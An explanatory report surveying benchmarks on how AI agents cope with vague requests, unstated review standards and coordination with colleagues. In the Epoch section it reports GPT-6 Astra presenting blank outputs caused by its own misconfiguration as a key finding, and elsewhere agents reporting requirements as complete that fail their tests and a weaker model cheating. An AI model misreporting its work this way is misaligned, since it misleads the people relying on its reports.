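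All six models did best with full detail and worst with the short version alone. Asking questions raised success by as much as 74% over the short version. The gains from asking and the remaining gap to full detail were statistically significant for every model. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its full-detail success rate, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 achieved up to 80%. DeepSeek-v2 achieved 59% and Llama 3.1 70B achieved 54%.

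For Claude Sonnet 3.5, these figures imply a success rate of roughly 50% or more with full detail and 23% or more with the short version alone. With questions, the rate was 39.6%. Removing detail therefore lowered the success rate substantially, and a short conversation recovered much of the loss.

Stronger models also coped better without any conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several solutions to make up for the missing information, which was so expensive that the researchers ran this condition on only 100 of the 500 issues. A good programmer can sometimes recover a missing error message by reproducing the bug. Where an agent can recover what the short version left out, the fixed-penalty view's prediction that better models will make up the loss looks right.

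Some of the success may not carry over to private work. Qwen 3 Coder often filled the gaps from its own knowledge, and its correct assumptions may have inflated its score. SWE-bench uses well-known public projects, but a model is much less likely to know what went wrong with one company's sign-up form.

The experiment's conditions differed from real use in ways that partly offset each other. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their short versions with real issues that annotators had judged underspecified, and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages and links, as well as half-finished thoughts. Real users therefore tend to leave in some of the technical clues that the experiment took out. But they may also be less cooperative than the simulated user. Lv, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead built the benchmark in *RealClawBench* from real sessions between developers and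 agents. Its requests are more natural, but a request that was vague from the start has no complete version to compare it with. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left naturally vague issues out of their experiment for that reason.

Their results also give limited evidence on how much added context helps. Agents could ask which files needed changing, though they could also have worked this out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it got this information and 38% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty. Still, it makes sense that the newer model gained less, because it was better at finding the files itself.

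Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it knew the files, at 52% against 55%. With only about 90 issues in the smaller group, that difference could easily be chance. But its records show that it often acknowledged the user's answer and then searched the code for the same information anyway. An agent that carries on with its usual routine gets little use from a document or a colleague's memory.

### Noticing that something is missing

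Vijayvargiya and colleagues had forced the agents to ask questions because most would not do so on their own. In a second experiment, they randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the short one and let it decide whether to ask. Their instructions ranged from telling the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success. An ideal agent would ask about every short issue and almost none of the full ones.

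| Model | Asked about short issues, mild instructions | Asked about full issues, mild instructions | Asked about short issues, strong instructions | Asked about full issues, strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
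| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked about nearly everything once the instructions encouraged questions, so its questions did not show that it had noticed missing information. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often when the instructions urged it more strongly. Only the two Sonnet models distinguished short issues from full ones well, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this best with instructions of medium strength. Only questions in the first three turns counted, because agents that did not engage early rarely recovered.

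Qwen 3 Coder programmed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, but it never asked a question when asking was optional. When the instructions required it to ask, it asked about six questions per issue and got more information than any other model. So it was able to ask, but its programming skill had not led it to do so without being told. The experiment can't show whether Qwen failed to notice the missing information or noticed it and guessed, because its behavior would be the same in both cases.

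This gives some support to the barrier view, because a model could do very well on complete issues and still show no sign of a skill that vague requests require. But models can clearly learn to ask for missing details, since Claude Sonnet 4 did so to a useful degree. The paper suggests that current training may overemphasize finishing the task. Training on tasks with complete instructions and nobody to talk to does little to teach a model when to stop and ask.

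### Asking something useful

A model can notice that information is missing and still ask a poor question. To measure how much information each model obtained, Vijayvargiya and colleagues converted the text of the task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, once before the conversation and once after. They then calculated 1 − cos(P, Q), where P and Q are the two vectors. The result is zero if the vector's direction doesn't change, and it grows as the answers add new content.

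Llama scored lowest, at 0.101. It averaged fewer than three questions per issue, and they were often too general, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek-v2's questions were too specific, covering code details that the user could not be expected to know. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced three questions regardless of the issue.

The two Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked about what they could not find there, such as how the program should behave or exactly how it was failing. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per issue and scored 0.171, close to the 0.179 that Qwen scored with six. In the sign-ups case, an agent working this way would look up the release dates itself and ask the manager only which number had to recover.

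The agent also has to use the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. This may be partly because Sonnet was already better at programming. The information measure also gives every new detail equal weight, so a long, irrelevant answer can score higher than a single word that settles the goal.

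A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. If an agent's guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess wastes W minutes, and a question takes up q minutes of somebody's time, then asking pays when

(1 − p)W > q

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that "sign-ups" means new accounts, a wrong guess would waste two hours, and a question would take the manager five minutes. Guessing would then waste 36 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it is 97% sure, guessing would waste less than four minutes on average, so it should proceed without asking. But real requests often have several gaps, and an agent that is 90% sure about each of five independent points has only a 59% chance of being right about all of them.

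The calculation requires the agent to know how sure it is and which facts affect the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses the second requirement. It measures how much different types of information affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train models to ask better questions. This treats asking as an ordinary skill that developers can train, much as the fixed-penalty view predicts.

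On the checking view, what matters is whether the agent can discover a wrong guess. If it guesses the wrong file, it will still see the bug when it runs the program, but if it guesses wrongly which customers the manager cares about, every test may pass. In that case, asking a question is the easiest check available. Writing more tests wouldn't help, because the agent would base them on the same wrong guess.

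### ShellBench: short requests and full folders

The models in *Ambig-SWE* are now old. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested much newer ones that November on everyday jobs such as choosing an appointment or checking a bill. They grouped more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants by subject, and developers built 100 tasks around common kinds of request. For the 90 tasks that an AI judge graded, the median request was 43 words long and the median workspace held 188 files. The files included emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs, some out of date.

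The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. The weakest model passed 18.8%.

The requests were short but not especially vague, so this is a poor measure of how badly AI copes with vague requests. In one, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner that evening. It must make a single choice instead of setting up a poll, write a concise note, explain why the near-misses fail, and name the files it used to determine the budget and timing. The information needed to choose is in the workspace. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that a private party has booked it. A second restaurant has two branches, and the reservation is at the more distant one. Messages from the guests mention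 allergies, a spending limit and the time by which one of them must be back at work.

Despite this clutter, the agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. Yet only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name all the required files. The request asked for the decisive files, although its wording left some doubt about which ones counted.

Such omissions were common in other tasks. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. Together, these figures imply that agents left out information they had already collected in 44% of all failures. The article gives the number of models as 13, but the paper has 12, so the article's percentages may come from a slightly different set of runs. Koc (2026), in *Introducing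 ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, concludes that finding information and preserving it through to the final answer are different capabilities.

Koc and colleagues also rescored the results without the requirements about naming sources and dealing with outdated information:

| Model | Original score | Without the source requirements | Without the outdated-information requirements | Without either |
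|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 74.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 68.0% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 39.7% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 31.9% | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Removing both sets of requirements eliminates about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures. The outdated-information requirements have more to do with context, since an agent can fail them by trusting the wrong record. For some of them, the agent must also state which record is out of date, so it could fail by ignoring the old record without saying so.

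GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts with the same settings, and failed the other 24.9% every time. Its overall failure rate was 37.5%, so about a third of its failures were on tasks it completed on another try. Missing information can't explain those failures, because the request and files were the same each time. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which gave both a pass and a fail to 6 of 40 submissions it graded repeatedly.

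A typical task had seven or eight requirements, and missing any one of them meant failing the task. If the requirements were independent, an agent that met each one 94% of the time would pass about 63% of tasks. The judge was also somewhat harsh. In a sample of its decisions, human graders agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

Clutter did cause some serious errors. In a task about freight charges, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, 79% did not include an adequate plan for collecting a child from school. A person who knew the family would probably have thought of the school run first, but an agent has to find the entry about it among many files and realise that it matters. An agent that planned around the school run without mentioning it would also have failed.

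Reading more does not seem to solve the problem. In the Claude Code harness, models read 61% more text from files than their own average, but their mean score was 42.9%, compared with about 45% in each of the other four harnesses. Harnesses differ in many ways, so the extra reading did not necessarily lower the score.

Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from missing context would require running the same tasks with the relevant facts written into the request, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did for software. ShellBench has no such version. Its results suggest that the best agents now find most of what they need in a messy folder, and that their failures often come from losing track of requirements or facts they already have. METR's scrambled-file experiment gave similar evidence with a much weaker model, o1, which did no worse when the file names became useless. ShellBench provides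 much less evidence about requests that leave the goal open, because its developers had to decide what counted as a good result before anyone could grade it.

### Whether people would do better

People also fail when a request is vague, so an AI's failure may be due to the request rather than the AI. *Ambig-SWE* defines an issue as underspecified if the missing information would prevent even an expert from solving it. Human programmers who could not ask questions would presumably do badly on such issues too, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test any people.

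People also fail on clear tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for METR's contractors the same way as for AI models and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. The researchers thought this figure was artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on. But it shows that a 50% success rate on long tasks is not obviously poor by human standards.

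Good human baselines for vaguely specified work are hard to find. ShellBench's reviewers checked that the tasks were realistic and fair, but that does not show how often a person would pass every requirement. OpenAI's test GDPval has a more suitable design. As Koc and colleagues describe it, experts compare a model's work with that of professionals from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. A similar comparison using vague requests would be informative, especially if both the professionals and the models could ask questions.

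METR's repository study comes closest to a direct comparison. The issue about statistical resampling consisted of a short title and one sentence noting that the current method did not reweight runs. It omitted what the weights should be and why they mattered. The maintainer still got full marks, while the contractor took more than five times as long and scored 0.25, and the models failed all 15 attempts.

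Only the maintainer had enough context to treat the sentence as a complete request. The reply that people also fail on vague requests is therefore fair if the AI is being compared with a stranger, but much weaker if it is being compared with the colleague who would otherwise do the work. Managers write short requests partly because they are used to working with people who can fill in the rest. An employee who has been told once that "sign-ups" means confirmed accounts will probably remember it next month. An agent will have that definition only if somebody has recorded it and the agent looks it up.

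## Unstated standards: when work passes its tests but a reviewer rejects it

Suppose an agent repairs the fault in the sign-up form. Confirmation emails go out again, and every automatic test passes. But the engineer who maintains the code sends the change back because the agent copied forty lines from another file instead of calling the function that already does the job, wrote no test to catch the fault if it returns, and left the documentation describing the old behaviour. The manager's request didn't mention these standards because any engineer on the team would have followed them unprompted.

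The repair passed automatic scoring by a program but failed holistic scoring, in which a person asks whether the work is usable as a whole. A program checks only the requirements somebody has coded. It is easy to test whether an email arrives, but hard to test whether next year's engineers will understand the repair.

In a real case from METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent had to add a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats an emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The request gave the function's name and inputs and linked to related code. The agent's version was about twice as long as the project developers' version. Unlike theirs, it began by checking that each input was of the right type. The developers' 26 test cases use only inputs of the right type, so they can't reveal this difference. Whether the extra checks are sensible care or clutter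 depends on the project's habits.

### Eighteen tasks graded both ways

METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the issues with a few basic tools and without seeing the tests.

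METR first ran the developers' own tests on the agent's work. Its staff then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it (add it to the official code) without substantial further work. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 submissions was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Type of fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
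|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style rules or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality, such as code that is long-winded or hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Each of the 15 submissions had at least three of the five types of fault, so a reviewer who overlooked any two types would still have rejected them all.

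Missing context probably explains little of this. METR's staff read all 18 issues and judged that they required no private knowledge, since both projects discuss their work in public and document it well. The agent also wrote working code about as often as expected from its record on cleaner tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, for which a success curve with b of 1.06 predicts 43% success on a 1.3-hour task. The measured rate of 38% is close to that, although with so few tasks the margin of error is 19 points either way. These tasks differed from the cleaner ones mainly in having requirements that the tests left out.

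The formatting errors don't fit the checking view well. A linter, a program that flags departures from a project's style rules, usually runs in seconds, but it helps only if the agent runs it. The agent had a command line, and METR had prepared a working development environment for each task. Yet about three quarters of the submissions had formatting errors, nearly as many as had poor documentation, which is much harder for a program to judge.

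METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the others. Work that passed the tests was therefore much closer to finished. The original jobs took 78 minutes on average, so even a submission that nobody could merge might save a maintainer half an hour, before counting the time needed to read it. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they came from its own staff rather than the projects' maintainers. In METR's earlier randomised trial, which supplied the tasks, experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

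The result calls for caution for other reasons too. Four rejections out of four are statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50% for work that passes its tests. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and, unlike many companies, set very high standards for documentation and style. METR also used a simple agent, and thought that project-specific instructions with good examples might have closed some of the gap.

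### Maintainers review 296 AI changes

Seven months later, METR (2026) published a larger comparison in which actual maintainers reviewed the changes. METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects that account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the changes. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

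The maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. They could accept a change or ask for revisions, and they gave a main reason for each one they did not accept. The jobs were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human originals and, judging by METR's figures, a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate anyone could expect from these reviewers and measures the AI against it. On that basis, about half of the AI changes that passed their tests were still not good enough to merge, and the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

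Reviewers also rejected changes for reasons other than style. Some had passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem, and others had fixed it but broken something else. These were faults in the program's behaviour that the tests had missed, so the reviewers were enforcing a standard that somebody had stated, at least in outline. Better tests could catch such faults, but not working code that is badly written.

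Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Opus 4 often failed only on code quality where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on just three more issues than Opus 4, but its code was better. This roughly fits the fixed-penalty view, which predicts that acceptance follows test scores after a delay. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, yet the maintainers found its code quality substantially weaker.

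The study gives the barrier view weaker support. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's issues, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Disagreement and bias among reviewers

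Reviewers disagree with one another to some extent, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a piece of work is unacceptable. METR's reviewers turned down about a third of the 47 human changes, all of which a maintainer had once accepted. A defender of automatic scoring could therefore blame the reviewers, and could also argue that they are harder on work they believe an AI wrote.

This kind of disagreement can't explain the whole gap, because it affected human work too. The sample included only 47 human changes, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even 55% would be much higher than their acceptance rate for AI work that had passed the same tests.

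The disagreement also mostly concerned finishing touches. METR asked how close each change was to being ready to merge, as a percentage. The human originals averaged 90%, and about 85% of them reached at least 80%. METR then applied a much easier standard to the AI changes, counting one as a success if it passed the tests and was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

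To limit bias, METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI. Maintainers could still have guessed, because they might have recognised a human change that the project had merged years earlier, and AI code can have a recognisable style. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests and told them that the changes had already passed an automatic check, both of which worked in the AI's favour.

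A more serious objection is that the 47 human originals were final versions, and human contributors usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments. The models had one attempt and no comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions would probably remove many of the faults. The acceptance rate greatly understates the usefulness of a model that can repair its code after one round of comments, though a reviewer still has to write those comments.

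METR's reviewers mostly worked alone, so the study does not show how often two maintainers would agree about the same change. Experts in other fields disagree too. On OpenAI's GDPval, whose graders also weigh style and format, experts agreed with each other only about five percentage points more often than an automatic grader agreed with them.

Automatic scoring can also reject good work. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding tests that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. METR checked for this error by having maintainers review 31 AI changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, and correcting for it barely changed the results.

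### Writing the standards down

If reviewers reject work for breaking unstated rules, an obvious remedy is to state them. This worked in the Bun port, where one instruction from Sumner stopped the agents' elaborate workarounds.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is a useful test of the idea because its agents get written guidelines. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) described the first version. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects built 150 tasks from their own repositories and spelled out what a change must do before they would merge it. Each agent got a short description of the task and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style, much like those a human contributor would find in the repository.

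The maintainers divided their criteria into "blockers", which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important points of quality. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score for the criteria they meet.

Most of FrontierCode's grading is automatic, but it covers much more than whether the program works. It checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. It also checks for changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. A language model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written description. These checks automate part of a reviewer's judgement. They can't cover everything a reviewer might object to, although each author looked for gaps by writing bad solutions that would pass.

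In one task, a good solution depended on a requirement that the guidelines left out. A C++ project printed its warnings in many places, and the agent had to create one function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for all of them. Some warnings ran over several lines, and the maintainer required the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest straight to the error output.

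A user would see the same text either way, so both versions would pass a test of the program's output. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The task's guidelines covered tests, formatting and which version of the code to start from, but not long warnings. An experienced programmer would probably infer the right approach from the function's purpose.

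Opus 4.8 scored highest of the models tested that June, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. General guidelines were clearly not enough for that generation of models. But Lu and colleagues did not run the same tasks without guidelines, so their results don't show how much the guidelines helped. The agents also lacked the maintainers' full criteria. They would surely have scored higher with them, since an agent given the rule about long warnings could quickly follow it.

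Writing out the full criteria would not help much in ordinary work, because it takes too long. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, some of it on building tests and trying to cheat them. No company would do this for a repair that takes an afternoon. A rule such as "add a test for every bug you fix" is worth the time to write because it applies to thousands of changes, whereas the rule about long warnings matters for one change and may occur to the reviewer only when that change breaks it. Written standards should therefore help most with recurring faults. For other faults, the agent needs to work out what a good reviewer would say.

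Newer models do better at this. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in the comparison Anthropic published that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 49.1%. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so the difference from June doesn't measure progress. The score also may not equal the share of the model's solutions that a maintainer would merge. Under the first version's rules, a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser matters, so that share is at least as high as the score and could be much higher.

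Outsiders can do little to check these numbers. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of an intermediate version of the benchmark, rated it "Not enough info" instead of endorsing it or calling it flawed.

### Standards outside programming

Software projects have unusually explicit standards, with linters, style guides and years of public reviews. Other professions rely more on what a competent person would think to mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 simulated tax jobs, includes a client named Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether completing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. An agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains.

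The agent did not mention that the tax break had a deadline. An owner must usually have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, and Anna would stop meeting that condition around the end of August 2027. House sales are often delayed, so a good accountant would have warned her. The agent would still get full marks under an answer key that covered only the two dates in the question.

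Epoch AI applied an employer's standards to its own work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The standard was a rubric, or list of requirements, that Epoch AI would also apply to an employee's work. A model had to meet every requirement before Epoch AI would consider the task safe to automate. The Remote Labor Index uses a similar standard. Its human evaluators judge freelance work against a professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

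In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They caution that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

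The best models did well on the clearly defined parts, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on those that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The program had run as instructed, but a researcher reading the report would want to know why so many answers were blank before drawing any conclusion from them.

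In a design task, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart so full of information that it was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer who did the same task made a clean, simple one. Examples can convey a standard that is hard to put into words, but the model had to notice what the good charts had in common, including what their designers had left out. Hong and colleagues found that picking up patterns from examples was a general weakness.

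This test is less protected against bias than METR's study of maintainers. Hong and colleagues do not say in their summary who applied the rubric or whether the graders knew which work came from a model. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a narrow sample. Still, the blank answers would be a mistake in any report, and an organisation that hopes to automate some of its work has little reason to reject work it could use.

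The overall verdict was the same for stronger models. In November, Hong found that six models fell short of the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capability.

Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes the average score harder to interpret. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the score will cover only the remaining work, and it could stay near 65% while models do more of the job.

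## Coordinating with people during the work

Epoch AI's models worked without human help, and none of METR's original tasks required an agent to cooperate with anyone. An employee looking into a fall in sign-ups needs other people's knowledge and permission. A repair that takes ten minutes to write may wait two days for a security engineer's approval, so an agent that writes it ten times faster saves only nine minutes.

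Other people's wishes can conflict, too. The marketing department may want a shorter form while the fraud team wants a longer one. People also interrupt, set deadlines and change their minds, so the employee has to keep track of unfinished work while starting something else.

Testing coordination with real staff is expensive and hard to repeat, because people learn, get tired and answer the same question differently on different days. Most tests therefore use language models to play the staff.

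### Simulated customers and a simulated company

An early test, *τ-bench* (2024), gives the agent the role of a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. The agent has to get information and authorisation from a customer, played by a language model, while following the company's rules. Most earlier tests gave the agent everything it needed in one opening instruction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that an attempt at any of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks succeeds only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the information the task calls for. The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also take actions. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), this reflects situations such as technical support, where the two sides solve a problem together.

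*TheAgentCompany* (2024) covers office work more broadly, with 175 tasks in a simulated software company. The agent uses the company's systems for managing projects, storing code, sharing files and chatting, and language models play its colleagues. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) explains that each task has several checkpoints, so an agent gets partial credit for unfinished work. The tasks are well scoped and don't build on one another. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task creates or resets its own environment and that the company has no history of past operations; this means colleagues can't remember earlier events, such as a promise the agent broke last week.

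Neither test is a good guide to the best current agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30% of TheAgentCompany's tasks, but that model dates from 2025. Audits have found faults in some of the original τ-bench's tasks and scoring, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). Tests from late 2026 are a better guide.

### ORGWorld: a day with no mistakes

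Wong's *ORGWorld* (December 2026) tests whether an agent can complete a full day of office work correctly without supervision. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday, nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

The agent has to work out its duties, handle routine requests and reprioritise as new events arrive. Meanwhile, it runs a project across several departments, and only its colleagues can complete the parts. Programs check the results, the timing and any prohibited actions. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action.

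Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 days (equivalent to 39), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4% (31). Of the 18 models, 13 solved less than 20%. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error on the top score is about 12 percentage points either way, so the order of the top two is less certain than their lead over those 13.

The all-or-nothing rule makes these scores look worse than the work probably was, as ShellBench's similar rule did. The table works backwards from the daily scores to the success rate on each duty, using illustrative numbers of duties and treating the duties as independent:

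| Share of days solved | Success on each duty, if a day has 10 | If a day has 20 | If a day has 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 55.4% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 96.1% |

If a day counts as solved only when all 20 duties are done correctly, an agent that solves one day in five could still be doing 92% of its duties correctly. Scoring mathematics the same way, by counting only unbroken runs of 20 correct answers, would lower GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath to about 62%. The scoring rule alone could therefore account for most of the apparent gap between the best agents' daily scores and their scores in mathematics.

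The number of duties probably doesn't fully explain the daily scores. The project's steps depend on one another, so one early mistake can cause several later duties to fail. When failures cluster like this, a given daily score implies a lower success rate on each duty than the table shows. A prohibited action can also make a day count as a failure even if the agent completed every duty.

The rule doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. With 20 duties, the agents in the top and bottom rows fail at 1.8% and 7.7% of them, so the weaker one makes more than four times as many mistakes for somebody to find. An employee who forgets one duty in 20 usually hears about it and fixes it the next morning. ORGWorld's rule suits Wong's question about unsupervised work, but it understates how useful an agent would be to a manager who checks its work.

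### Asking the right person and not following up

In a similar test of programming work, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in simulated engineering organisations with 26 colleagues, each with distinct responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a brief handoff, gathers the requirements from colleagues and records, which sometimes conflict, and then writes the code. The two best of 11 models passed about 63% of the tests of the required changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments.

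Xuan also gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the full requirements at the start. Their test scores rose by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments. If each assignment had five or six independent tests, a 63% pass rate would produce 8% complete success and a 79% pass rate about 28%, so the all-or-nothing rule alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Something other than missing information must have been stopping the agents on nearly every assignment.

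When Claude Opus 5.5 asked about a requirement, it went to the responsible colleague first 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. If a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again. For example, an agent investigating sign-ups might correctly ask the release manager what changed on the 12th, be told "let me check after lunch", and finish its report without the answer. Agents also left out requirements they had already learned about, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

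Keeping track of tasks gets harder as their number grows. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, completion rates for three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. That is about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46, so the agents finished more tasks in total but left far more unfinished. A person with 46 tasks would also leave some undone, but a good employee would warn the people waiting for them.

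### When a teammate causes trouble

The colleagues in these tests mainly hold information or carry out steps. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when a teammate is also difficult. It has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork.

Each model first does a task alone with all the facts. It then works in a small team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in one where a teammate creates a problem. That teammate follows a script of fixed lines, and other AI models classify each of the tested model's replies to select the next line. The remaining teammates are ordinary language models. Only tasks that a model can solve alone count towards its score, so that a failure reflects its teamwork rather than an inability to do the task.

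In teams without a problem, the five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 96% and 98%. A difficult teammate cost each of them at least 20 points. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. The default scores varied widely between aspects of teamwork:

| What the model has to do | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
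|---|---|---|---|
| Report a teammate's misconduct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse an unsafe shortcut | 98 | 97 | 93 |
| Draw out a fact whose importance its holder doesn't see | 94 | 91 | 92 |
| Repair work in which a weaker model cheated | 98 | 84 | 64 |
| Bring a distracted team back to its deadline | 67 | 94 | 84 |
| Act on a need that is nobody's job | 73 | 87 | 72 |
| Bring back an upset colleague who has gone quiet | 53 | 43 | 56 |
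| Hold out for the best joint deal | 30 | 16 | 8 |

The models did worst in negotiations. When working alone, the flagship models always found the split of resources with the highest combined value for both sides. They reached that split in 84% of runs with a calm partner, but in 14% with a partner who pushed and threatened to leave. In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to leave.

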